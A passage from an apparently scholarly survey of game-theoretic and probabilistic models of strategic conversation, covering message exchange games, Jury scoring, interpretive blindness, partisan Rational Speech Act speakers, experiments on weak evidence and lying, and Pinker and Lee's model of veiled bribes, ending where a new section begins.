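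| Keep returning | Bill Clinton wants to bring the 1992 campaign back to the economy again and again | After every turn, it happens at some later turn | Neither |

(The literature calls the "avoid" pattern a *safety* condition, which has nothing to do with Asher and Lascarides's safe implicatures. *Avoidance condition* prevents confusion.)

Feynman allegedly spent more than eight hours preparing a lecture, then opened it by asking his students what they should discuss. They tried to stump him, but he always found a way to reach his topic. Even after an hour on it, the next question could take him off it, so no finite stretch of the lecture guaranteed success. A provisional agreement is a "reach" goal, while a lasting one is "reach and stay". Similarly, nobody can guarantee a lasting agreement in a zero-sum game, because the opponent can always disagree on the next turn.

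Asher and colleagues rank these goals with the *Borel hierarchy*, a mathematical measure of the complexity of sets. Roughly, a goal's level depends on how often its description switches between "some turn" and "every turn". "Reach" and "avoid" each use only one of these, so they are on the first level. The other two use both, so they are on the second. Combinations of second-level goals are called *Muller conditions*, for example when a speaker must reach a topic and stay there while also answering attacks again and again. A debater who wants to land at least as many good attacks as her opponent in the long run has a third-level goal. For every margin, however small, there must be some turn such that, at every later turn, her tally trails her opponent's by no more than that margin.

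The ranking is a better guide to which goals are harder to verify than to which are harder to achieve, though they present it as the latter. Justin's goal of making Janet say whether she has seen Valentino is on the first level, yet he can't guarantee it, because she can avoid the question forever. A player who has only two words, *a* and *b*, and must keep using both forever has a second-level goal, but she can easily achieve it by alternating, which requires remembering only the word she used last.

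The lawyer can do better than Justin by widening his goal. He wants Bronston either to give a direct answer or to be seen never giving one. Every possible play satisfies this, and the lawyer's strategy is to keep asking. Asher, Hunter and Paul, in *Games in linguistics*, describe a television interview that went this way. In December 2016 Jake Tapper asked Mike Pence, then the vice-president-elect, whether he knew that the transition team had requested a security clearance for Michael Flynn Jr. Pence repeatedly dodged the question, and each time Tapper pointed out that he hadn't answered. Tapper never got a direct answer, but he eventually got Pence to strongly imply that he had known.

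One of the formal results is wrong. The preprint puts consistency and responsiveness on the second level whenever a player can guarantee them, and Asher and colleagues take this as support for treating conversation as infinite. But the theorem behind this result also covers their own example of a player who loses if she ever says *b*. She can guarantee a win by always saying *a*, yet her goal is on the first level because it only requires avoiding something. Never contradicting oneself is also a first-level goal, since a single contradiction loses the game. Only rules that let a player recover from lapses, such as "be caught up with your opponent's attacks again and again", need the second level.

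### Keeping score

The Jury also enforces some standards of good conversation. It gives each of a player's turns the score

(COH + RES) × CONS × P(Good) × win

- COH (coherence) is 1 if every part of the turn connects to something in the conversation so far, and −1 if not.
- RES (responsiveness) is 1 if some part of the turn connects to the opponent's last turn, and −1 if not.
- CONS (consistency) is 1 until the player contradicts herself, and 0 from then on.
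- P(Good) is her credibility, the Jury's probability that she is a "good" type of speaker. It starts at 1, and every successful attack multiplies it by a number below 1, which is smaller for more damaging attacks.
- "win" is 1 if she could still achieve her goal, and 0 if no continuation would achieve it.

Suppose a witness has suffered one successful attack, which multiplied her credibility by 0.6. She now gives a coherent, responsive and consistent answer, and her goal is still within reach. The turn scores (1 + 1) × 1 × 0.6 × 1 = 1.2. If she had ignored the question and continued her earlier story, the turn would have scored (1 − 1) × 0.6 = 0. A remark unconnected to anything would have scored −1.2.

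A player wins only if her average score stays above a half in the long run. If the average is over her own turns, she can't win once her credibility falls to a quarter, because even a perfect turn then scores only a half. Three attacks like the first would bring this witness's credibility below a quarter, since 0.6³ is about 0.22.

The formula penalizes bad turns less once a player has lost credibility, so a witness whom nobody believes loses almost nothing by babbling. It also leaves no room for recovery. In a malpractice case, a lawyer asked a witness whether the surgeon "tore apart" a nerve. The witness agreed, then said he wasn't sure he would put it that way, and the lawyer seized on the change. Strictly applied, the formula gives the witness zero for the rest of the trial, though a real jury might accept the correction. Asher and colleagues acknowledge that the model needs to allow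 for successful retractions, and in a note to the published version they describe the scoring function as a preliminary attempt.

### Quayle and Bentsen

In the 1988 vice-presidential debate, Dan Quayle faced repeated questions about his qualifications. He said he had as much experience in Congress as Jack Kennedy did when Kennedy ran for president. Lloyd Bentsen replied that he had served with Kennedy, who was a friend of his, and added, "Senator, you're no Jack Kennedy." Quayle called this unfair, and Bentsen pointed out that Quayle had brought up Kennedy himself.

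Quayle's literal claim was about experience. Bentsen attacked its implication that Quayle was comparable to Kennedy as a politician. In the model, a reply to an attack must show either that the claim is true or that the player never made it. Quayle could have said that he was comparing only their years in Congress. His complaint did neither, and Asher and colleagues think it amounted to accepting the attack. They set the multiplier for his credibility to zero, so all his later turns score zero and he loses.

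This describes the exchange well, but it is hardly a prediction, because they chose the zero knowing how the debate had gone. What the Jury is judging also matters, because their Jury is the American electorate, which elected Quayle's ticket that November.

### The senator's suits

When a reporter asked about suits, Cullen Sheehan, Senator Norm Coleman's spokesman, said that the senator had reported every gift he had ever received. When she objected, he repeated the sentence and added that they would not respond to unnamed sources on a blog. She then asked, "So Senator Coleman's friend has not bought these suits for him?" He repeated the sentence again, and then seven more times in two minutes.

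His first reply could be an indirect answer, and the remark about the blog is a defence of not saying more. After that he only repeated himself. Asher and colleagues propose that a player who makes the same move on three or more successive turns can't win, because the Jury starts to suspect that the true answer would be damaging. If the reporters had been limited to one question and one follow-up, he would have got away with not answering.

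Scoring his turns leads to a similar verdict. Suppose his first two turns earn the full 2 points each, and the Jury judges the remaining eight coherent but unresponsive, which earns 0. His average is 4/7 after seven turns and exactly 1/2 after eight, which is no longer enough to win. By the tenth turn it is 0.4.

But this assumes that the Jury hears the later repetitions as unresponsive. A supporter of the senator might hear each one as a correction that tells the reporters he has already answered. The supporter would then give a score of 2 every time.

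### Juries that disagree

*Bias in Semantic and Discourse Interpretation* (Asher and Paul, 2018) traces such disagreements to the links between remarks, which speakers often leave unstated. "Julie isn't coming. The meeting has been cancelled" can mean that the meeting was cancelled because Julie isn't coming, or that she isn't coming because it was cancelled. Listeners agree on what the sentences say but use their own assumptions to fill in the link.

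Asher and Paul's *Strategic conversations under imperfect information* adds *types* to the game to represent these assumptions. A player's type covers their beliefs and habits, including beliefs about the other player and the Jury. The Jury also has types, and the paper describes three for Bronston's case.

| How the Jury takes the Zurich reply | Has the lawyer won? |
|---|---|
| As an implied "no", and that is enough | yes |
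| As a comment, so Bronston has not answered | yes |
| As an implied "no", but the lawyer must press him | not yet |

A lawyer should ask again if he expects the Jury in the last row, and can stop if he expects either of the others. Bronston loses before all three if he says a plain "yes" or "no", since they assume that either would incriminate him. The Zurich reply gives him a chance before the last Jury, so it is his best option whichever Jury he expects. The trial jury resembled the Jury in the first row, and the Supreme Court resembled the one in the last.

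This could explain why both men were content to leave the reply as it was. The explanation is historically doubtful, because the creditor's lawyer was looking for money and had little reason to think about how a future jury would judge a perjury charge. He may not have noticed the gap in the reply.

In Sheehan's case, the Jury does not know whether he is honest and the senator didn't receive the suits, or dishonest and covering up. An even-handed Jury starts by giving each possibility a probability of 0.5. It assumes that an honest spokesman would say a plain "no" in one of the next three rounds of questions, with equal chances for each round. A dishonest one is equally likely to admit the truth in the first, second or third round, or to hold out through all three. If Sheehan repeats his answer once more, two thirds of the honest cases and three quarters of the dishonest ones remain possible,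 so the probability that he is honest falls to (0.5 × 2/3) / (0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 3/4), or about 0.47.

A partisan Jury starts with a 0.7 probability that the spokesman is honest. It thinks an honest spokesman might well keep repeating himself, but a dishonest one would give in within three rounds. The last column of the table shows a Jury that also starts at 0.7 but has the even-handed Jury's expectations of how honest and dishonest spokesmen behave.

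| More repetitions | Even-handed Jury | Partisan Jury | Partisan start, even-handed expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After hearing the same sentence three more times, one Jury is certain that Sheehan is dishonest and the other that he is honest. They disagree because they expect different things of an honest man. The last column shows that a favourable starting opinion does not explain the difference. The even-handed Jury's expectations are not neutral either, because they rule out the possibility that an honest spokesman would refuse on principle to discuss gossip, which is roughly what Sheehan said he was doing.

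Asher and Paul propose that an unbiased Jury should reach the same verdict if the players swap roles, and should start with balanced beliefs about them. They conclude that a Jury is "almost surely" biased, because a starting probability picked at random from a continuous range has no chance of being exactly 0.5. This is true but not very worrying, since even 0.501 counts as a bias. The repeated sentence raises a more serious problem, because two Juries can both update their beliefs correctly and still disagree more than before.

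In *Games in linguistics*, Asher and colleagues accept that conversation alone won't produce fair judgement, which needs outside constraints. They say a Jury should consider at least two contrary types, though they suspect that two are rarely enough. Disagreement over interpretation has limits, because nobody takes an emphatic "no" to a yes-or-no question to mean "yes".

### Interpretive blindness

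The feedback between trusting a speaker and interpreting what the speaker says may be stronger when people rely on only a few sources. Asher and Hunter (2021), in *Interpretive Blindness*, consider a learner who cannot check the facts directly and follows one body of testimony, such as the output of a news channel. The learner has two hypotheses about it. One, with probability 0.6, treats the testimony as 80 per cent trustworthy, and the other, with probability 0.4, as 20 per cent. After one instalment, the probability of the trusting hypothesis becomes

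(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.86

and after two more it is about 0.99. The new instalments need not contain anything new, since repeating the old ones has the same effect.

The learner may also assume that a trusted source covers everything important, and so doubt whatever it leaves out. As trust in the source approaches certainty, the probability the learner assigns to a fact reported only elsewhere falls towards zero, and the learner can no longer learn from it. Asher and Hunter call this *interpretive blindness*.

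One remedy would be to judge sources by higher standards, such as consistency or accurate predictions. Asher and Hunter argue that this can fail if the testimony is *argumentatively complete*, meaning that the people giving it can answer any doubt that rival testimony raises. A skilled climate-change denier, for example, always has something to say against even the most careful scientific argument. Message exchange games require something similar of a winner, who must have a reply to every attack. A Jury that rewards speakers for always having a reply may therefore reward speakers who are wrong.

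Asher and Hunter (2022), in *When learning becomes impossible*, describe blindness as a natural consequence of Bayesian inference under mild assumptions, but one of the assumptions is not so mild. The figures 0.8 and 0.2 are the degrees of trust in the testimony under each hypothesis, yet the calculation uses them as the probabilities of hearing it. An unreliable channel is just as likely as a reliable one to broadcast again, and perhaps more likely to repeat itself. If the two probabilities were equal, the learner's trust would stay at 0.6 however often the channel broadcast. The model therefore describes people who treat a source's persistence as evidence of its honesty, which many people may do but Bayes' rule does not require.

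### Putting numbers on a Jury

Actual Juries have to reach a verdict in finite time. *Evaluating Conversational Success* extends the game with scores that count for less the later they come. If each turn counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, everything after the twentieth turn carries about 12 per cent of the total weight, so a large enough lead by then cannot be overturned. But if players know the weights, they can work out when talking stops being worthwhile, and backward induction becomes a problem again. Asher and Paul solve this by making players uncertain about how the Jury scores them and when it will stop listening.

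This makes the model more realistic and harder to test. An analyst would have to estimate how much each attack damages a speaker's credibility, what the Jury expects of honest people, and what the speakers believe about the Jury. Even responsiveness, which seems observable, depends on who is listening, as the Sheehan case shows. Zheng and colleagues adapt the Jury's score to trial transcripts. They think reproducing the original function would be valuable, but depart from it partly for practical reasons. *Different Games in Dialogue* (2023) adds more to estimate by combining the players' characters with the type of conversation.

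The model also assumes that listeners already know what a remark could imply. Asher and colleagues take implicatures from linguistic theory and study how they survive attack and denial. They do suggest why Bronston's reply implies "no" rather than "yes". "No, but the company had one" is coherent even without "No, but", whereas "Yes, and the company had one too" sounds wrong without "too". That explanation comes from their theory of coherence and would be the same without a Jury.

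The classification of goals is easier to use because it does not need these estimates. Even without knowing how much the Jury will care, a lawyer can see that no strategy will force a witness to answer, and that asking again will put either an answer or an evasion in front of the Jury.

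## Speakers who argue for a side: probabilistic models

The *Rational Speech Act* (RSA) model derives implicatures as probabilities, whereas message exchange games take them as given. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced it in 2012 as a model of helpful speakers. Changing the speaker's utility function lets the RSA model represent a speaker who argues for a side and a listener who takes this into account.

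### The standard model

*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes three layers of reasoning. Let *w* be a state of the world and *u* an utterance. ⟦*u*⟧(*w*) is 1 if *u* is true in *w* and 0 if not, and ∝ means "in proportion to", scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

- The *literal listener* rules out the states in which the utterance is false: L₀(*w* | *u*) ∝ ⟦*u*⟧(*w*) × P(*w*)
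- The *speaker* knows *w* and chooses an utterance with the literal listener in mind: S₁(*u* | *w*) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(*w* | *u*) − C(*u*)])
- The *pragmatic listener* works back from the utterance to the state that would have led the speaker to choose it: L₁(*w* | *u*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *w*) × P(*w*)

C(*u*) is the effort of saying *u*, and α measures how reliably the speaker picks the best option. A speaker with a high α almost always picks it, while one with an α near 0 is about equally likely to pick any true utterance.

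In the exam example, suppose the only replies are "some passed" and "all passed", both take equal effort, and it is equally likely that all the students passed or only some did. A literal listener who hears "some" still gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. With α = 1, a speaker who knows that everyone passed says "all" twice as often as "some", so the probability of "some" is 1/3. If only some passed, the speaker always says "some", because it is the only true reply. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore gives a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3), or 3/4, that not all passed. With α = 4, the probability is 94 per cent.

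The term log L₀(*w* | *u*) makes the speaker cooperative. It increases with the probability that the literal listener assigns to the truth, so it is highest when the listener is certain of the truth. It is minus infinity when the utterance is false, because the literal listener then assigns the truth zero probability. Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's rule amounts to a product of truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner.

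### A speaker with a favourite conclusion

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, add a reward for belief in a conclusion *g* that the speaker favours. Leaving out effort, the payoff becomes

log L₀(*w* | *u*) + β × log L₀(*g* | *u*)

where β is the strength of the speaker's bias. If β is 0, this is the standard model. A biased speaker still never says anything false, because the accuracy term is unchanged.

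Suppose three critics have eaten at a restaurant. The number who liked it is equally likely to be zero, one, two or three, and the restaurant is "good" if at least two did. A speaker can give the exact count, say "At least one liked it", or say only "Three critics have eaten there". Before anyone speaks, the chance that the restaurant is good is 1/2. "At least one liked it" rules out a count of zero, so a literal listener raises the chance to 2/3.

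Now suppose the speaker is a promoter who always makes the true claim that most favours the restaurant. If two or three critics liked it, he gives the exact count, which shows that the restaurant is good. If only one did, the exact count would show that it is not, so he says "At least one liked it". If none did, he says only that they ate there. A listener who knows his strategy and hears "At least one liked it" infers that exactly one did, and lowers the chance of "good" from 1/2 to 0. The listener rules out the other possibilities in the same way as in the unravelling of used-car sellers' secrets.

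Real promoters do not always find their best claim. With α = 1 and β = 1, the promoter chooses each utterance in proportion to L₀(*w* | *u*) × L₀(*g* | *u*). That product is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 for "At least one liked it", 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 for "Three critics have eaten there", and 1 for an exact count of two or three. If one critic liked the restaurant, the promoter says "At least one" with probability (2/9)/(2/9 + 1/8), or 0.64. If two or three did, the probability is (2/9)/(2/9 + 1/8 + 1), or 0.165. Given that the promoter says "At least one", the chance of "good" is 0.33/0.97, or 0.34.

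| How reliably the speaker picks the best option (α) | Chance of "good" after "At least one liked it", from a promoter (β = 1) | The same, from a helpful speaker (β = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| perfectly | 0 | never says it |

The weak claim "At least one" hurts the promoter less if he is careless, because careless promoters sometimes say it when they could have said "All three". If he is careless enough, it even helps him slightly. When a helpful speaker says it, the estimate stays at its literal value of 2/3, because she is equally likely to say it whether one, two or three critics liked the restaurant.

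Listeners often don't know which kind of speaker they are hearing. They can then infer the speaker's bias and the state of the world together:

L₁(*w*, β | *u*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *w*, β) × P(*w*) × P(β)

Suppose the listener thinks the speaker is equally likely to be the helpful one or the promoter, both with α = 1. After "At least one liked it", the chance that the speaker is the promoter rises to 0.61, and the chance that the restaurant is good falls to 0.47. If the speaker had said "Exactly one liked it", the listener would have known that the speaker was the helpful one, since the promoter never says that.

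A speaker may anticipate this too. In an appendix, Barnett and colleagues describe a speaker who is penalized for looking biased and may therefore hold back the strongest argument.

Scontras and colleagues suggest separating what an utterance conveys from what the listener ends up believing. On their measure, an utterance conveys the states to which the pragmatic listener gives a higher probability than the bare literal meaning would. A listener can therefore register an implicature and still think it false, as Justin does with Janet. But applied to the promoter with α = 1, the measure implies that he conveys that exactly one critic liked the restaurant, since the probability of that state rises from 1/3 to 0.66. He was trying to suggest the opposite. Seeing through him is different from understanding what he meant, and the model does not separately represent what he has publicly committed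 himself to.

### The stick contest

A weak argument for a conclusion can make people believe the conclusion less, which psychologists call the *weak evidence effect*. *Perceiving Speaker’s Certainty* summarises earlier experiments in which people who received weak favourable evidence about a public policy thought success less likely than people who received none. These results do not show that people were thinking about a speaker's motives. Considering one weak cause of success may keep people from thinking of others, or they may compare the evidence with a standard that it doesn't meet.

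Barnett and colleagues looked for a difference that only reasoning about a speaker would produce. In their game, two contestants see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, that are hidden from a judge. The judge must decide whether the average is longer or shorter than 5 inches. One contestant wins a prize if the judge says "longer", the other if the judge says "shorter", and the judge knows this. Each contestant may show the judge one stick. They can't invent sticks, so they can select evidence but not lie.

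Suppose the "longer" contestant shows a 6-inch stick. At face value, this raises the expected average to 5.2 inches, because the other four should average 5. But if 6 inches is the longest the contestant has, the others lie between 1 and 6 inches, and the expected average falls to about 4.

The researchers recruited 804 people online and kept the 723 who followed the instructions and passed an attention check. Participants first saw a sample set of sticks and chose which one each contestant would show. They then acted as judge, saw one stick, and moved a slider from 0 to 100, where 50 meant no opinion. Two thirds of them (485) expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these people saw a stick only an inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, they gave an average rating of 34.7, well against the contestant. The other 238 averaged 50.1, so the weak stick did not sway them.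 An earlier sample of 708 people showed the same pattern.

Comparing the models gives weaker support. The main rival model has no speaker. In it, people compare each piece of evidence with a reference point, and evidence that falls short counts against the conclusion. The scores below penalise flexible models, and lower scores are better.

| Model | Score (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Reference point fixed at neutral | 57.7 ± 9.9 |
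| Reference point estimated from the data | −13.3 ± 9.6 |
| Partisan RSA, same for everyone | −13.3 ± 9.5 |
| Partisan RSA, informed by each person's choice as contestant | −16.4 ± 9.1 |

The RSA model performs only as well as the rival model when it uses one estimated bias for all participants. It does better once it accounts for what each participant expected contestants to do, but the difference is small relative to the standard errors. The rival model did not use this information. It might do equally well if its reference point rose with a person's expectations of the speaker, and Barnett and colleagues accept that the two approaches are compatible.

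The difference between the two groups of judges is therefore better evidence than the scores. But the experimenters measured expectations rather than assigning them, so some other trait could explain both answers. Playing contestant first may also have prompted people to think about motives. Some people who expected weaker sticks had a strategy in mind, such as to "show some variation to gain trust".

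### Argumentative strength

The idea that people choose words to support particular conclusions is older than RSA. The French linguists Jean-Claude Anscombre and Oswald Ducrot developed it by 1983 as an alternative to theories in which talk only transmits information. For example, "Few critics liked the restaurant" and "A few critics liked the restaurant" can describe the same number of critics, but the first counts against the restaurant and the second counts in its favor.

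Arthur Merin gave the idea a mathematical form in 1999, in a model of talk as a contest over an issue. Cummins and Franke (2021), in *Rational Interpretation of Numerical Quantity in Argumentative Contexts*, adopt Merin's measure. The strength of an utterance *u* as an argument for a goal *G* is

log [P(*u* | *G*) / P(*u* | not *G*)]

"At least one liked it" is certain to be true if the restaurant is good and has a one-half chance of being true if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, which turns even odds into 2 to 1, so the literal listener gives a probability of 2/3 to the restaurant being good. So Merin's measure and the partisan term in the RSA payoff rank claims for the same conclusion in the same order, as long as listeners take words literally.

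When listeners also draw implicatures, a logically stronger claim can be a worse argument. In Cummins and Franke's example, a conference will succeed only if more than 120 people attend, and any number of registrations from 0 to 200 is equally likely. An organiser could say "More than 100 people registered" or "More than 110 people registered". Taken literally, these have ratios of 6 and 12, so 110 is the better choice. (The paper prints 11 by mistake.)

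But 110 is an oddly precise number, and a listener may wonder why the organiser didn't say 120. Suppose nine times in ten, listeners take "more than 110" to imply "not more than 120", and "more than 100" to imply "not more than 150". If a claim is usable only when both its literal content and its implicature are true, the ratio is 2.6 for "more than 100" and 1.2 for "more than 110", so the organiser should say "more than 100".

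Cummins and Franke also propose that a sceptical listener should raise their belief in *G* only if the utterance is a better argument than anything the speaker could probably have said if *G* were false. "At least one liked it" fails this test, because the promoter can say it about a restaurant that only one critic liked. They illustrate this scepticism with Bill Bryson's parody of a car advertisement, in which the car beats one rival for handling, another for mileage and a third for repair costs. Bryson concludes that it lost every comparison the advertisement leaves out. Because speakers may overlook their best argument, Cummins and Franke relax the rule to cover only the claims that a speaker could realistically have found.

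Cummins and Franke tested the approach on the 2014 Research Excellence Framework, an official assessment of research at British universities. Newspapers turned the results into several rankings, so a university could choose which one to publicise. The researchers collected the announcements of 39 of the 40 institutions with the highest average grades and used them to check three predictions.

When universities claimed a place in the "top 10" or "top 20", they used round numbers close to their true rank. Cardiff was sixth on average grade but announced that it was in the top five universities, which is true if the Institute of Cancer Research doesn't count as a university. Universities also preferred the ranking on which they did better. Of the 19 that ranked higher on average grade than on "research power", which also counts the number of staff, nine mentioned their grade and none mentioned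 power. Of the 19 that ranked higher on power, 11 gave priority to power and two to grade.

The third prediction, that an effective arguer should avoid boasts that weaker competitors could also make, failed. Several universities announced that they had some "world-leading" research, which was true of 151 of the 154 institutions. Cummins and Franke plausibly suggest that the writers may have counted on readers not knowing this, but had no evidence about what readers knew. According to Linglib's *Argumentative Framing*, experiments by Macuch Silva and colleagues in 2024 also found that the side people have to argue for influences which quantity words they choose.

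### Lying to a suspicious listener

The accuracy term, not goodwill, prevents all of these speakers from lying. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, replaced accuracy with the quality of the listener's choices but kept the speaker entirely on the listener's side. In their simulations, the listener chose among objects whose value depended on shape and colour, and the speaker could send one message about the value of a single feature. Speakers with the new payoff told the truth only about a third of the time, because exaggerating a feature's value steered the listener to a better object. Their listeners chose well in the immediate situation but, on average, slightly worse in other situations than listeners who had heard the truth.

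A speaker who lies for gain has to consider whether the listener will believe the lie. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, model both the speaker and the listener. The speaker weighs what each possible report would earn against the chance that the listener will challenge it. The listener weighs the reward for catching a lie against the penalty for a false accusation. To estimate the chance of a lie, the listener considers how common each true state is and what a speaker would report in it.

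Each side's best choice depends on the other's, so this reasoning could continue forever. Oey and colleagues end it by assuming that players expect a mixture of opponents, some who challenge at random, some who reason one step ahead, and others who reason further ahead.

In their experiment, 212 students each played 100 rounds against a computer that they believed was another person. The sender drew ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and reported the number of reds. In one condition, if the receiver accepted the report, the sender earned a point for each red marble reported and the receiver earned a point for each blue one. A sender caught lying lost 5 points and the receiver gained 5. A receiver who challenged a true report earned 5 points fewer than they would have by accepting it. The goal was to win by as many points as possible.

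A sender who draws 4 reds and reports 4 finishes the round 2 points behind if the receiver accepts the report. A report of 7 puts the sender 4 points ahead if the receiver accepts it and 10 behind if the receiver challenges it. So, if the receiver would accept the truth, lying gives the sender a better expected result when the chance of a challenge to the 7 is below 3/7. A receiver who hears "7" should challenge it if the chance of a lie is above 5/19, or about 26 per cent. That chance depends on the mix of marbles in the box. Ten draws produce exactly 7 reds about 12 per cent of the time if half the marbles are red, but less than 0.1 per cent of the time if a fifth are.

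Oey and colleagues found that people lied more when the truth was worse for them. When red marbles earned the points, each extra red marble drawn cut the odds of lying by about a quarter. People also adjusted the size of their lies, and how suspicious they were, to the mixture of marbles in the box. One simpler theory is that people exaggerate a little, as far as their conscience allows, and another is that they expect challenges at random. Both predict that the mixture makes no difference. In a second experiment, people adjusted their lies to what their audience believed, even when they knew the audience was wrong.

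These results are evidence against the idea that liars are guided only by their own scruples. They are weaker evidence about the exact depth of reasoning, since modellers usually fit the mixture of opponents to human behaviour instead of measuring it separately.

### Listeners who allow for deceptive types

In *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, Madhyastha (2026) models the reader of a news claim as an RSA listener who can reason only a few steps about why someone would make the claim. In one version of the model, the speaker may be honest or deceptive. Madhyastha concludes from this work in progress that a reader who is partly aware of speakers' motives can be worse off than one who is unaware of them.

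For example, when the teacher says "some passed" to hide that everyone did, she misleads a listener who reasons one step and expects her to be helpful, but not one who takes her words literally.

Madhyastha's data are claims that fact-checkers had labelled, with no record of who believed them, so they do not show that real readers behave this way. The model predicts the labels well, but Madhyastha attributes most of its success to the prior assumptions about the source, which for one dataset come from the speaker's past record. That supports distrusting people who have often been wrong, whether or not one also reasons about their intentions.

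### Can a free payoff explain anything?

If modellers can give speakers any goal they like, they can explain almost any reaction to almost any remark. In the restaurant example, "At least one liked it" lowers the chance of "good" to 0 when it comes from a perfectly calculating promoter, but raises it to 0.67 when it comes from a helpful speaker. It raises the chance to 0.91 when it comes from a rival restaurateur who wants the listener to think badly of the place (with α = 1 and the same strength of bias), because the rival would have preferred to say "Exactly one" if that were true. A modeller who saw only the listener's reaction could therefore choose the speaker's bias to fit it.

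The experiments avoid this partly by fixing the goals in advance, with a known prize in the stick contest and a table of points in the marble game. A single value of β also has to account for the reactions to sticks of every length, and a value that fits some of them may not fit the others. The best safeguard in the stick contest is that participants said which stick they expected to see before they judged one. Without that information, the partisan model did no better than a model with no speaker.

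Even there, the experiment's results can't be used to separate how biased people think a contestant is from how carefully they think the contestant chooses. Every true stick is equally informative, so α and β matter only through their product. A mildly biased but careful contestant can therefore lead to the same predictions as a strongly biased but careless one.

Outside the laboratory, it helps to know what else the speaker could truthfully have said. Cummins and Franke could look up the rankings that each university left out, so they could test one of their predictions. A lawyer questioning a witness usually has no such list and has to guess both the witness's bias and the missing alternatives from the same few answers. Several combinations may fit those answers equally well.

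## Deniable speech: veiled bribes, insinuation and dogwhistles

Speakers can exploit the fact that when several motives could explain a remark, a listener can't easily hold them to one. Suppose a police officer stops a driver for running a red light, and the driver says, "So maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here." A corrupt officer will recognise this as a bribe. An honest officer may too, but the driver can say he only wanted to pay the fine on the spot. He has *plausible deniability*, because he can disown the implied message without contradicting what he said. The implied offer is unsafe by Asher and Lascarides's test, which is an advantage for the driver.

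### The driver and the officer

Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, work out when a veiled bribe is the driver's best choice. The driver doesn't know whether the officer is honest. If he says nothing, he gets a ticket either way. If he offers money openly, a corrupt officer lets him go and an honest one arrests him. His expected cost depends on these quantities:

- *q* is the proportion of officers who are honest.
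- c₀ is the cost of the bribe, c₁ the cost of the ticket and c₂ the cost of an arrest, from lowest to highest.
- *d* is the directness of the remark. "I've learned my lesson" is low on this scale, and "If you let me go without a ticket, I'll pay you $50" is at the top.
- Lc(*d*) is the probability that a corrupt officer accepts the bribe, and Lh(*d*) the probability that an honest officer makes an arrest.

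The expected cost of a remark is then

*y* = *q*[c₂Lh(*d*) + c₁(1 − Lh(*d*))] + (1 − *q*)[c₀Lc(*d*) + c₁(1 − Lc(*d*))]

The first pair of square brackets contains the average cost of meeting an honest officer, and the second contains the average cost of meeting a corrupt one.

Suppose the bribe is $50, the ticket costs $100, an arrest costs the equivalent of $1,000, and half the officers are honest. Offering no bribe costs $100. If every honest officer responds to an open bribe with an arrest and every corrupt one accepts it, an open bribe costs an average of 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 50, or $525. If a veiled bribe is clear enough for every corrupt officer to accept but too vague for any honest one to make an arrest, it costs an average of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50, or $75.

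A veiled bribe helps the driver only because honest and corrupt officers react to it differently. If both were equally likely to act on any given remark, the cost would change at a constant rate as that likelihood rose, so the lowest cost would always come from either an open bribe or silence. The driver would do best to offer money openly if the proportion of honest officers were below (c₁ − c₀)/(c₂ − c₀), which is about 5 per cent here, and to keep quiet otherwise.

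Honest officers have a reason to be slower to act than corrupt ones, because some innocent drivers make the same ambiguous remarks and an officer who arrests one may face a charge of false arrest. Lee and Pinker (2010), in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, suggest that a corrupt officer might take the money once he is 80 per cent sure of the offer, while an honest one waits until he is 99 per cent sure. The driver should then choose words that leave an officer between 80 and 99 per cent sure. This works only while enough innocent drivers use the same words. If more than 99 in 100 drivers who suggested "taking care of it here" meant a bribe, the honest officer could make the arrest.

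Few veils would work perfectly. The table applies the formula to some invented probabilities, with half the officers honest.

| What the driver says | Corrupt officer accepts | Honest officer arrests | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | $100 |
| "I've learned my lesson" | 10% | 0% | $97.50 |
| "Maybe we could take care of it here" | 80% | 2% | $89 |
| The same, where honest officers are stricter | 80% | 10% | $125 |
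| "If you let me go, I'll pay you $50" | 100% | 100% | $525 |

Rearranging the formula shows that a veiled bribe beats silence only if Lc/Lh is greater than *q*(c₂ − c₁) / ((1 − *q*)(c₁ − c₀)). With these costs, a corrupt officer must be more than 18 times as likely to take the money as an honest one is to make an arrest. If only one officer in ten were honest, the corrupt officer would only have to be more than twice as likely.

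A driver does better with a perfect veil than with silence or an open bribe wherever some officers are honest and others corrupt, whatever the mixture. The theory therefore predicts that drivers will become vaguer as the share of honest officers grows, but only if veils are imperfect.

### What people would say to the officer

Lee and Pinker tested whether people do become vaguer. They asked Harvard students to imagine driving through a fictional former Soviet republic, where the police stop motorists on false charges of speeding. For each of eight counties, the students learned the cost of a bribe, a ticket and an arrest, and how many of the officers were honest. They then divided 100 points among four replies, which ranged from "I've really learned my lesson" to "If I give you a fifty, will you just let me go?" Only 26 of the 51 students recruited finished the questionnaire, and the analysis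 covers 23.

An arrest always cost ten times as much as the bribe. A ticket cost nine times as much as the bribe in half the counties and twice as much in the others. The students favoured more direct replies where tickets cost more, and vaguer ones where more officers were honest. They also tended to think that an honest officer was less likely to make an arrest over a hint than a corrupt officer was to take the money. The theory depends on this difference.

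But the students had first played practice rounds in which the model determined the outcomes. The replies in the main task were new, so the students were not just repeating phrases that had worked, but the practice may have taught them that hinting works.

Students often hinted at a bribe even when every officer was corrupt and offering the money outright was the cheapest reply.

### When the penalty is embarrassment

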